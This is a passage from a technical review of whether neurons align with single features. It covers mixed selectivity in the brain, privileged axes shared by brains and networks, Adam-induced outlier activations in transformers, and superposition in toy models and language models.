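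The model penalises activity and weights but not extra cells. This may be why it can't explain the neurons that Karantzas and colleagues recorded in monkeys, which have a high baseline firing rate and signal by firing either above or below it. The model would split each of these neurons into two.

### What mixed neurons make possible

A rotation never changes what a linear reader can extract, so linear mixing adds no new abilities, but nonlinear mixing does. Two variables that are each on or off give four possible cases, which can be sorted into two groups in 16 ways. With one neuron for each variable, a linear reader with a threshold can perform 14 of these sortings. The other two both separate the cases where the variables agree from those where they differ, with the group labels swapped. If a third neuron fires only when both variables are on, the reader can subtract twice its activity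 from the sum of the other two, which gives 1 when the variables differ and 0 when they agree.

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues found this kind of mixing in 2013 in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Neurons combined the identity of the pictures with the type of memory test in nonlinear ways. This gave the population's activity enough dimensions for a linear readout to sort the task's conditions in a very large number of ways. The number of dimensions was lower in trials where the monkeys made a mistake. This suggests that the mixing is useful, though a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the drop in dimensions.

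Mixing can also protect against noise. In 2020, Jeffrey Johnston, Stephanie Palmer and David Freedman calculated that nonlinear mixed selectivity often gives far fewer decoding errors than pure selectivity for the same number of spikes, in many cases by orders of magnitude. A small example, worked here, shows how. Let two features each have four possible values:

| | One neuron per value | One neuron per combination |
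|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8 | 16 |
| Active for any input | 2, at a rate of 10 | 1, at a rate of 14.1 |
| Sum of squared activities | 200 | 200 |
| Total activity | 20 | 14.1 |
| Distance between inputs that differ in one feature | 14.1 | 20 |
| Decoding errors with noise of 2.5 on every neuron | a little over 1% | about 0.05% |

The code with a neuron for each combination has a smaller share of its neurons active, uses less total activity and makes less than a twentieth as many errors, yet each neuron depends on both features. This is a serious problem for the argument that sparse codes align features with single neurons. The previous section's theorem about categories still holds, but only if we count the 16 combinations as the categories.

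The combination code needs many more cells, and every cell uses energy at rest. For five features with four values each, it would need 1,024 neurons instead of 20. Its errors are also worse when they happen. With two features of four values each, nine of the 15 possible mistakes get both features wrong. The code might still suit a brain with plenty of neurons and a few features to combine, but a brain with many features could combine only some of them.

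Mixed neurons in a recording could therefore have at least three explanations: flexible readout, protection against noise, or variables whose extreme values don't occur together. Dorrell and colleagues propose the third without rejecting the first, and note that researchers still need a principled way to tell these explanations apart.

### Face cells and decision cells

Some recordings show single neurons that match single variables. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compares face-selective neurons in macaques with the units of a β-VAE, an artificial network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. The network trains on unlabelled pictures, with a penalty on the compressed description that tends to give each number a separate meaning,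 such as the age or gender of a face.

Higgins and colleagues found that the network's units matched single neurons closely, and more closely than the units of the other models they tried. The comparison pairs individual neurons with individual units, so rotating either set should weaken the match. The result is therefore evidence about the neurons' axes as well as about the information in the population.

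The match was not complete. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, describe it as several neurons with a high one-to-one correspondence. Their own model of this type didn't seem to represent details such as the position and size of the eyes, which earlier work had found encoded in primate face areas. So a β-VAE's variables can't be all the variables these areas represent.

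Frontal cortex is a harder case for alignment because its neurons are often thought to mix variables in a disorderly way. In 2019, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats as they weighed uncertain evidence about a smell against the size of the likely reward. The results challenged the idea of disorderly mixing. The neurons fell into distinct groups by response profile, and each group matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision. Neurons that sent their output to the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, carried a combined estimate of value.

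Hirokawa's group compared the clustering with what they would expect if all the response profiles came from one smooth cloud with the same correlations. This does much the same job as rotating the population would, because a random rotation blends the cells and blurs any groups into such a cloud. The clusters are therefore good evidence that the neuron axes are special.

But the variables these neurons align with are less obvious. Confidence depends on both the difficulty of the smell and the rat's choice, so an experimenter who considered only smell and choice would have called the same neurons mixed. Rigotti's and Hirokawa's results differ partly for this reason and partly because they come from different animals, brain areas and tasks.

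### Rotated recordings from mouse V1

Bordelon and Pehlevan ran the most direct test of whether real neuron axes save energy. They found that mouse V1 used less activity than random rotations of its own responses, even when they capped the firing rates of the rotated neurons, used only some of the stimuli or processed the calcium signals differently.

Population sparseness, like lifetime sparseness, was higher in the real code than in the rotated ones, and both gaps grew with the number of neurons in the sample. We would expect this of any sparse population, whatever its neurons represent, because in a larger sample each rotated neuron blends more cells and is rarely silent.

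### Axes that brains and networks share

Another way to test whether neuron axes are special is to check whether they recur across brains. If the axes are arbitrary, two brains could represent the same information along different, rotated axes. Suppose two people each have two units, one for each of the same two independent variables. Each unit in the first person then has a partner in the second with a correlation of 1. If we rotate one person's code by 45 degrees, the best correlation for each unit drops to 0.71. Standard comparisons of whole populations would give the same result before and after the rotation, because the distances between responses don't change.

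In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) developed a measure of this kind that can also compare populations of different sizes. They gradually rotated the activity of artificial vision networks and found that the original axes matched those of other networks better than chance, even when the networks differed in design or training images.

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to brains. They found axes that were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the resources needed for wiring, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. They give no effect sizes in their summary.

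A later study that Khosla co-supervised does give numbers, for language. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 language models with brain scans of people reading sentences. They matched each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue in the scan) to the model unit that correlated with it best, and then tested the match on new passages. As a control they repeated this after randomly rotating the model's activity:

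| Sentences | Average correlation, original units | After random rotation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
| 243 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |

The correlations are tiny, partly because each one uses a single unit to predict a noisy voxel, but rotation lowered the average for all 12 models in both experiments. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that best matched the voxels, and it matched them clearly better than the original units did. They report that the original axes come much closer to the best possible match in vision and hearing.

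These comparisons show less about neurons than the word "axes" suggests. A voxel pools signals from very many cells, so the result requires only that cells with similar tuning sit close together. De Varda and colleagues held the brain data fixed and rotated only the models, which tests whether the models' units are special. An axis can also recur across people and machines without representing a single recognisable feature.

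Shared axes are not evidence for an energy cost either, because the artificial networks used no metabolic energy. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on energy. They prove that if two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and a linear map with an offset can turn one network's activity into the other's, then their privileged axes must also line up. On this view, difficult tasks have few solutions, so brains and artificial networks end up with similar ones.

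These axes may also help a network perform. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching one layer of a reference network and others for differing from it. For every layer they tested, the networks trained to match classified new images more accurately. But the measure of alignment also responds to differences between whole populations, so the networks trained to differ may have done worse because they had to avoid a useful arrangement of the images, regardless of their axes. A fairer control would keep the reference network's geometry and change only its rotation.

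*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that agreement between separately trained networks can disappear when one compares them neuron by neuron. The disagreement with Khosla and Williams is partly about how closely axes must match to count as shared. Axes can match better than chance and still be far from identical, as in the language models.

The cause of the shared axes is also uncertain. Nonlinear activation functions such as ReLU are the usual explanation, but in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) found brain-like specialised units in layers whose outputs pass through no such function. They used all of a vision model's units to predict one person's brain scans, kept only the units with the largest weights, and measured how well those units alone predicted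 the scans. In some models, a small set of the original units did much better than an equally small set taken after a random rotation of the axes. In a few transformers, the small set of original units did as well as the model's principal components, which are chosen to capture as much variance as possible.

Among vision transformers with the same architecture, those trained without labels, or on images paired with text, had more specialised units than those trained to name the objects in pictures. Robinson and Bonner suggest that the step-by-step procedure that adjusts each weight during learning may favour features that line up with single neurons, and that something similar could happen in brains. Their brain data came from a single participant, so it isn't clear how far the result applies to other people.

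## What plays the part of an energy cost in artificial networks

Engineers usually train a network to reduce its prediction errors, with no penalty for how active its neurons are. The hardware doesn't add a penalty either, because a graphics chip processing a dense list of numbers takes as long to multiply by 0 as by 7.3. Some designs save electricity by running only a few blocks of neurons for each input, but this doesn't favor lining up features with single neurons within a block.

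Many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This penalty can't favour the neuron axes by itself, because the sum stays the same if we rotate a layer's activity and adjust the weights on either side to compensate.

Something else must therefore make the neurons special, if anything does. The main candidates are the functions that networks apply to each neuron, the penalties or noise that engineers add, and the optimiser that adjusts the weights. Some networks also become sparse without any penalty. None of these factors necessarily produces special axes, sparse activity and interpretable neurons together.

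### Functions that act on each neuron separately

ReLU sets negative activities to zero. Rotating the activity before ReLU generally gives a different result from rotating it afterwards, but the order doesn't matter if the rotation only relabels the neurons. For example, swapping the two entries of (5, −1) gives (0, 5) whether the swap comes before or after ReLU. Only relabellings have this property for every input, so ReLU distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, but training might still not align features with them.

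Bird tested this by designing activation functions that act along directions other than the neurons' axes, then checking which set of directions the trained network's activity followed. In one example, he applied tanh, an S-shaped function, along 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons.

The networks were small autoencoders trained to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits or small photographs. Bird chose a form of gradient descent that treats all directions alike, and left out normalisation and penalties. He also removed the activation function before the layer he measured, because its limits on activity could have produced a pattern without any learning.

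To find where the activity lay, he swept a narrow cone around each plane defined by two preferred directions and counted the population vectors inside it. A vector counted as inside if the cosine of its angle with the centre of the cone was at least 0.9, so at least 81% of its squared length lay in that direction.

After training, the count rose and fell as the cone passed the preferred directions. These swings reached about 90% of the dataset in some planes but were close to zero in many others. Untrained networks showed almost no swings. When the preferred directions differed from the neuron axes, the activity did not cluster around those axes.

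This is strong evidence that an activation function can cause alignment, at least in small networks. It is weaker evidence that each direction represents one thing. Bird found directions that matched recognisable categories, but he notes that clustering across a whole dataset doesn't prove this. His result also can't explain special axes in parts of a network where no such function acts.

### Penalties and noise

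An engineer can also add an energy cost deliberately. Besides the simulations that accompany their theorems on nonnegativity, Whittington and colleagues tested their constraints on a standard set of computer-generated pictures that vary in six independent ways. They used a variational autoencoder, whose training already penalizes the size of its internal code, and they required the code's values to be nonnegative and added a penalty on weights.

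The resulting neurons generally matched single properties better than those of any β-VAE the researchers trained, even though the β-VAE was designed for this purpose. Adding the floor at zero to the β-VAE improved it too. So a suitable penalty and this floor can together produce interpretable neurons, at least for pictures whose properties vary independently.

Noise can have a similar effect without any penalty on activity. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues added random noise to networks' training inputs and found that the neurons came to fire sparsely. They showed that the noise implicitly adds three terms to the training objective. When the networks had to reconstruct noisy photographs, their neurons developed receptive fields like those in the visual cortex.

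A simple calculation made for this report suggests why it helps for neurons to stay inactive. Suppose noise with a variance of 1 reaches a ReLU neuron whose input is otherwise zero. The neuron's output then has a mean square of 0.5. If a negative bias lowers the average input to −2, the mean square falls to about 0.006. A neuron that stays well below its threshold until its feature appears therefore adds very little noise. Noise of equal size in every direction favors no particular axes, so in this example ReLU makes the neuron axes special.

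These pressures don't always give each feature its own neuron. Victor Lecomte and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it incidental polysemanticity. They studied a small autoencoder with more neurons than features, where each input contained a single feature. An L1 penalty on activity pushed each feature onto one neuron, but chance determined which one, so two features could end up on the same neuron.

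Suppose a feature begins with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 onto two neurons. The penalty lowers both by the same amount, say 0.1, while the need to reconstruct the input keeps the length of the weight vector at 1. The weights become 0.81 and 0.58. Repeating this drives the smaller weight to zero, so the neuron that started with the slightly larger weight ends up with the whole feature.

Sometimes two features start with their strongest weights on the same neuron. If both drive it in the same direction, each one also triggers the other's output, and the resulting errors push them apart. But neurons in this model can have negative activity, so one feature can drive the neuron up while the other drives it down. A ReLU at the output then removes the false signal, and no error separates the features.

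With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. We would expect about five pairs to do so, half of them with opposite signs. Two or three neurons would then respond to two unrelated features, even though 900 neurons were available. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise inside the network could cause the same problem. Activity in such a network is sparse and the neuron axes are special, but a few neurons still respond to two unrelated features.

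### Outliers in the residual stream

The residual stream, the running list of numbers that a transformer's layers share, is a useful test case because no activation function acts on it directly. In theory, its coordinates are no more special than any rotated set, but Tim Dettmers found that some of them take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate.

Elhage and colleagues reproduced these outliers in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once during the test.

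They also measured the kurtosis of each token's list of values, which doesn't depend on a threshold. If features point in random directions, each one contributes a little to every coordinate, and both these contributions and their sums look like draws from a bell curve, so the kurtosis should be 3. In the real model it was far higher, and a random rotation of the activity brought it back almost exactly to 3. High kurtosis is evidence that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 would not rule this out, because features that themselves follow a bell curve could also give 3 along special axes.

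Elhage and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it, subtracts the average across coordinates and gives each coordinate its own adjustable scale. They replaced it with a version that has one shared scale and doesn't subtract the average, but the outliers remained.

Rounding was another possible explanation, but Elhage and colleagues found evidence against it. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model might gain by keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. Rotating the whole trained model would then be expected to increase its error, but the error hardly changed.

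They also trained models with fixed rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model, all the layers shared the same rotation. The outliers disappeared from the stream but appeared in the axes the layers used for their calculations. In another, every read and write had its own rotation, and only slight traces of the outliers remained. Both models performed as well as the original. The outliers therefore seem to need many layers working in the same axes, but the model can work without the outliers.

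The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimiser that engineers use to train most transformers. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's past gradients. On the first step, this division cancels the gradient's size and leaves only its sign.

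Suppose two weights have a gradient of (3, 1). Adam's first step is along (1, 1), ignoring the minus sign that makes the error fall. If we describe the same weights in axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but this is (1.41, 0) in the original axes, so only the first weight changes. Gradient descent moves along (3, 1) in the original axes whichever axes we use to compute the step.

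Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, finds that Adam has this dependence, as do other methods that apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately. Gradient descent doesn't have it, with or without momentum (a running average of past gradients), and neither do Muon and Shampoo, which rescale whole matrices of weights.

He also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had different, rotated weights inside their attention heads. These heads select which earlier words to use. With gradient descent, the two models in each pair behaved alike. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine attention differed by 56%. The experiment shows that Adam depends on the axes, but Singh didn't study outliers, so it doesn't show whether this dependence produces them.

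### Testing Adam directly

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each of two optimisers, Adam and gradient descent plus momentum. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam, but stayed close to the bell-curve value throughout with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error.

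That difference in training length leaves some doubt, because models that learn so differently might also differ in other ways. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, avoided most of this problem by running Adam's calculations in randomly rotated axes and then rotating each step back. This keeps Adam's scaling but removes its link to the neuron axes. They compared optimisers on models with 130 million parameters:

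| Optimiser | Average kurtosis | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which also scales each weight's step | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, trained eight times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent, trained eight times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| Adam in rotated axes | 3.0 | 26.8 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Rotating Adam's calculations removed the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy. This is much better evidence than a comparison with a slower optimiser.

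But all five models also had two design changes, normalisation with a single shared scale and a modified softmax. Ordinary softmax turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere, usually on the first token. The modified version lets the shares add up to less than 1.

When Kaul and colleagues restored ordinary softmax, the kurtosis under rotated Adam rose from 3.0 to 323. Restoring a separate scale for each coordinate raised it to 381. So Adam's choice of axes can't be the only cause.

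The rise with ordinary softmax comes mostly from the first token. In longer training runs that kept ordinary softmax, rotating Adam reduced the kurtosis for later tokens from 142 to 20, but only from 515 to 446 for the first.

Elhage and colleagues showed that outliers can form without LayerNorm's special treatment of coordinates. LayerNorm could still have an effect, and Kaul and colleagues' result suggests that separate scales can sustain outliers when Adam's usual contribution is absent.

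He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, changed the design and the optimiser independently. Their alternative design removes the usual normalisation, weakens each layer's contribution to the stream and controls attention in another way. Their alternative optimiser runs Adam in rotated axes that it learns during training. On their version of kurtosis, 1 means that all coordinates are equally active:

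| Design | Adam | Adam in learned, rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Without the usual normalisation | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Each change alone reduced the outliers, and the two together nearly eliminated them. The design change also worked in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary Adam, where the peak stayed below 10, compared with more than 600 in the standard design.

He and colleagues suggest that the design matters partly because it affects how similar the network's activity is for different inputs. In a larger model, the layer with the strongest outliers also had the most similar activity across inputs, with an average correlation that peaked above 0.8. If most inputs produce nearly the same population vector, one large shared component can dominate the activity.

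They also found that making Adam less adaptive, by adding a larger constant to the number it divides by, generally reduced outliers. In an image classifier that learned at similar speeds with both optimisers, gradient descent again produced fewer outliers than Adam.

Adam may benefit from the usual axes of the parameter space, even if the outliers are unnecessary. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of that space. Kaul and colleagues saw almost no such loss, so the effect may depend on how the parameters are rotated.

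Changing the optimiser late in training may do little. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and about the same on the other two. Caples and Neuhaus had guessed that special axes would survive a switch from Adam to gradient descent, because gradient descent doesn't favour any axes and so would not move features off them.

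### What the outliers do

Some extreme outliers are called massive activations. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), they are between 1,000 and 10,000 times the typical size and always occur in the same few coordinates. In one Pythia model, these are coordinates 130, 357 and 966.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found the same three coordinates in the standard version of Pythia-410M. In two other versions, trained from different random starting points, the top three were entirely different. The final top three had taken the lead by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and kept it. So the coordinates depend on chance early in training, much as which neuron represents which feature depends on chance in Lecomte and colleagues' model.

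Adam then helps to maintain the large coordinates. Weight decay continually shrinks the weights that feed them, and McClendon and colleagues measured how strongly the training gradient counteracts this. Before Adam's scaling, the gradient's effect was about a hundredth of the strength needed to offset the decay. After scaling, it was strong enough for the large coordinates but almost absent for randomly chosen ones.

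Weight decay resembles an energy cost because it limits how large the activity gets. In a smaller model, the peak size of the largest coordinate was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay setting, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. But weight decay doesn't determine which axes carry the activity.

Researchers disagree about whether the outliers are useful. *S2D* (2026) treats their extreme size mainly as a side effect of optimisation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they help the network rescale its activity during normalisation. Its evidence includes Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS, two recent models with little or no sign of massive activations. In Qwen3-Next, the largest value in the stream was only 38.5, yet coordinate 1572 was consistently larger than all the others. Unusually large coordinates also persisted in GPT-OSS.

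Other experiments suggest that at least some outliers serve a function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) cites work in which outliers disappeared from small GPT-2 models after researchers gave the attention layers adjustable biases, which can presumably serve the same function. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that outliers disappeared from small transformers when researchers replaced either Adam with gradient descent or softmax attention with a ReLU version.

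Both views can be partly right if the network needs a large vector at some token and Adam concentrates it in a few coordinates. McClendon and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Large activity at the first token weakens the training gradients that collect there, and the researchers found that the weakening depended on the overall size of the token's vector, whichever large coordinate they silenced. A rotation doesn't change that size, so the gradients would weaken just as much if a single value of 3,000 were spread evenly over 1,024 coordinates, with about 94 in each.

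If this is right, the optimiser has made a few axes special without making them meaningful. The top three coordinates stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text, so we can't learn what a passage says from which coordinates are largest. They would also make a measure of sparseness misleading. If one coordinate is at 3,000 and the other 1,023 are at 1, the population measure *S* is above 0.99, even though no coordinate is zero. The same coordinate is large for every such input, so it has no lifetime sparseness.

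Features of the text might still line up with some coordinates. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that the directions found by sparse autoencoders align with the outlier coordinates, but they give no figures.

### Sparse activity without a penalty

Each transformer layer contains a block of neurons with an activation function. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2023), Zonglin Li and colleagues counted how many of these neurons were active when the function was ReLU. About half were active before training. After training, an average of only 3.0% were active in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B16, an image model. Larger models had a smaller share of active neurons, and none of the models was trained with a penalty on activity.

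The start of training may explain part of this. Suppose the weights that read from a block are still random, with an average of zero. For a target **y** and neuron activities *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the expected squared error is

|**y**|² + *s*(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …)

where *s* is the average squared length of a neuron's outgoing weights. The second term has the same form as an L2 cost on activity. Until the outgoing weights have learned something, activity only adds random errors to the output, so training lowers it. Once an input to a ReLU neuron falls below zero, the neuron is silent and its gradient for that input is zero as well.

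Li and colleagues proved a related result for networks with random output weights. The result applies only at the start of training, because the network later learns to use its activity. The squared cost also doesn't make the neuron axes special by itself, since rotating the activity vector doesn't change the sum of squares. ReLU makes them special by giving each neuron its own threshold.

Most current language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their neurons rarely output exactly zero, and researchers measuring sparsity have to decide which values are small enough to ignore. In 2025, James Liu and colleagues presented TEAL, a method that sets the smallest inputs to each weight matrix to zero while the model is running. They could remove 40% to 50% of these inputs in Llama and Mistral models with little loss of accuracy. TEAL covers more of the network than Li and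 colleagues' count, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that needs half of its activities is not very sparse.

Li and colleagues also trained networks on random labels and on random inputs, and their activity still became sparse. Random inputs contain no faces or edges, so a network can become sparse without its neurons representing anything recognisable.

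## What happens when features outnumber neurons

Most of the results in favour of alignment assumed at least one neuron for every feature. A network with fewer neurons than features has to leave some features out or use superposition, in which several features share the same neurons. Sharing causes errors mostly when two of those features occur together, which rare features seldom do. Rare features can therefore share neurons with few errors when neurons are scarce, although they gave the strongest incentive to align when neurons were plentiful.

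### Two features in one dimension

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to squeeze *n* features through *m* hidden units, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then reproduce them:

**h** = *W***x**  **x**′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x** + **b**)

Here **x** lists the feature values and **b** is a bias. Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature in the hidden space, and the network uses the same directions to read the features back. A feature is active with probability *p* and otherwise zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

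Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, with two on-off features and one hidden unit. The features push the unit in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*):

| Features | Hidden unit | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
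| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are active. If each is active independently with probability *p*, both are active with probability *p*², and the average error is 2*p*². If the network uses the unit for only one feature and always outputs zero for the other, the average error is *p*. Sharing the unit gives a lower error whenever *p* is below a half. It reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02 at *p* = 0.1, and from 0.01 to 0.0002 at *p* = 0.01.

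The comparison slightly understates how well a dedicated unit does, because the bias could make the network output the missing feature's average instead of zero. That reduces the error to *p*(1 − *p*), and sharing then has the lower error only if *p* is below a third. For rare features, this correction makes almost no difference.

The ReLU at the output is essential. Half of the variance of *h* comes from the other feature, so a linear reader can't account for more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. An analyst who tests for a feature with a linear reader could therefore get a poor score and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the feature.

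### What changes as features become rarer

When features are common, the trained networks give the *m* most important ones a dimension each and drop the rest, much as principal component analysis does. As *p* falls, they start storing features in opposed pairs like the one in the table, beginning with the less important features. As *p* falls further, they arrange features as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

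Three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, at strength *t*, the readings along the three directions are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2, and ReLU removes the two false negative values. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the network can't distinguish this input from one with no active features.

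Elhage and colleagues studied a network with two features and one hidden unit, mapping how the representation of the second feature depends on its importance and on how rare the features are. The network either doesn't represent the second feature, uses the unit only for that feature, or uses it for both, with sharp transitions between these outcomes. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version without biases and found that, if both features are common and important, they can also end up pointing in the same direction, so the network can't distinguish them.

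The neat shapes may occur only in small models, as Elhage and colleagues suspected, but *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found that the basic trade-off survives in a much larger version. The study used 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input. Narrow networks stored some features and gave the others almost no weight, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider networks stored more features, until at a critical width every feature had a direction. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

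The transition follows from comparing the average error of omitting a feature with that of storing it. An omitted feature causes an error whenever it is active, so its average error is proportional to *p*. A stored feature is also active with probability *p*, but its error then grows with the number of other active features, about *np*, and shrinks as the number of dimensions, *m*, increases. Its average error is therefore roughly *np*²/*m*, apart from a logarithmic factor. Storing every feature becomes worthwhile when *m* exceeds about *np* × log(1/*p*). For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is 265 times a constant that is around one in theory. A few hundred dimensions can therefore be enough for 10,000 features, because the number needed depends mainly on how many features are active at once.

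### A privileged basis without alignment

These results do not yet concern single neurons. Applying any rotation *R* to the hidden units leaves the network's output unchanged, because (*RW*)ᵀ(*RW*) = *W*ᵀ*W*. The hidden axes are therefore arbitrary, and it makes no sense to ask whether a hidden unit stands for one feature.

Elhage and colleagues therefore added a second ReLU, at the hidden layer, which makes the neuron axes special. For each level of feature rarity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and examined the best one. When features were common, neurons tended to be monosemantic, meaning each responded to one feature. As features became rarer, neurons became polysemantic, combining a few features at first and then more. The same network could contain both types.

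The floor at zero rules out the opposed pair, since one neuron can't signal a second feature by going negative. Features can still share neurons. For example, ten features can each have a different pair among five neurons, with a weight of 0.71 to the two neurons in the pair and −0.71 to the other three. A single active feature at strength 1 drives its two neurons to 0.71 each. Reading back with the same weights gives 1 for that feature and zero or less for every other, so the second ReLU recovers it exactly. But each neuron responds to four of the ten features, and errors appear as soon as two features are active together.

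The hidden ReLU in this model does nothing useful, and training tends to produce networks that bypass it. So Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which requires the ReLU because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron again represented one feature when features were common, but many represented more than one when features were rare. The most important features usually had their own neurons. Many of the other neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for one or more others. Someone who examined only the strongest responses of these neurons would think each one represented a single feature.

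A privileged basis therefore lets features align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, since the rotated code for brightness and speed had polysemantic neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues count features as in superposition only if their directions overlap and one decoder can still recover them all.

### Would a cost on firing prevent sharing?

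In the toy models, an L1 penalty on the hidden activity removes superposition, but the network makes larger errors because it stops representing the less important features. The energy argument seems to predict this result.

The result didn't carry over to language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to train models with sparse activity, down to one active neuron at a time. This eliminated superposition, but neurons still responded to several features.

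They explain this with one on-off neuron and four equally likely features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next word. Language models train on cross-entropy, which measures how surprising the correct word is on average. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words. Its loss is then ln 2, or 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions.

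This is a serious counterexample to the fourth claim in the chain, that sparse codes align features with single neurons, because no code with any activity can be sparser than one with a single active neuron. The counterexample depends on the training objective. Bricken and colleagues note that under squared error, a monosemantic neuron can do as well as a polysemantic one, or even better.

### Enough neurons in cortex, too few in a language model

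Whether neurons are scarce depends on what we count as features. Klindt and colleagues think that even the visual cortex probably has fewer neurons than the world has hidden variables, such as the presence of an elephant in a scene. But an animal needs to represent only the variables it has learned to use. In the human medial temporal lobe, neurons far outnumber the things a person can recognise. Waydo and colleagues estimated that each neuron there responds to dozens of these things. If so, a shortage of neurons can't be the reason each one responds to so many.

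It is therefore reasonable to assume that many parts of the cortex have enough neurons, but less reasonable to assume that the connections between areas have enough fibres. Elhage and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the brain uses sparse codes within an area and compresses them to send over a limited number of fibres. Superposition would be most useful in those fibres.

The opposite assumption fits a language model better. Language models store information about people whose names probably appear less than once in a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and there are a great many people, places and phrases this rare. An ordinary layer also calculates every neuron's output for every token, so a neuron reserved for one obscure person uses as much computation as one that is often active.

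Elhage and colleagues considered a network in which only active neurons use resources. It could replace a neuron that serves several features with one neuron for each, which would reduce interference without using more resources. Superposition would then probably no longer be the best solution. This argument is very close to the energy argument for brains.

But neurons also use energy when they are silent. If a neuron serves ten rare features and fires once per second on average, its spikes use about as much energy as keeping it and its glial cell at rest, according to the revised rodent figures. Ten dedicated neurons could split the same spikes between them, but they would need ten times the resting energy, making the total more than five times as large. Sharing a neuron therefore saves resting energy, which matters most for rare features, but it uses more energy on spikes if it requires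 extra activity. The brain's total energy use doesn't clearly favour one neuron per feature.

### Sparse coding in reverse

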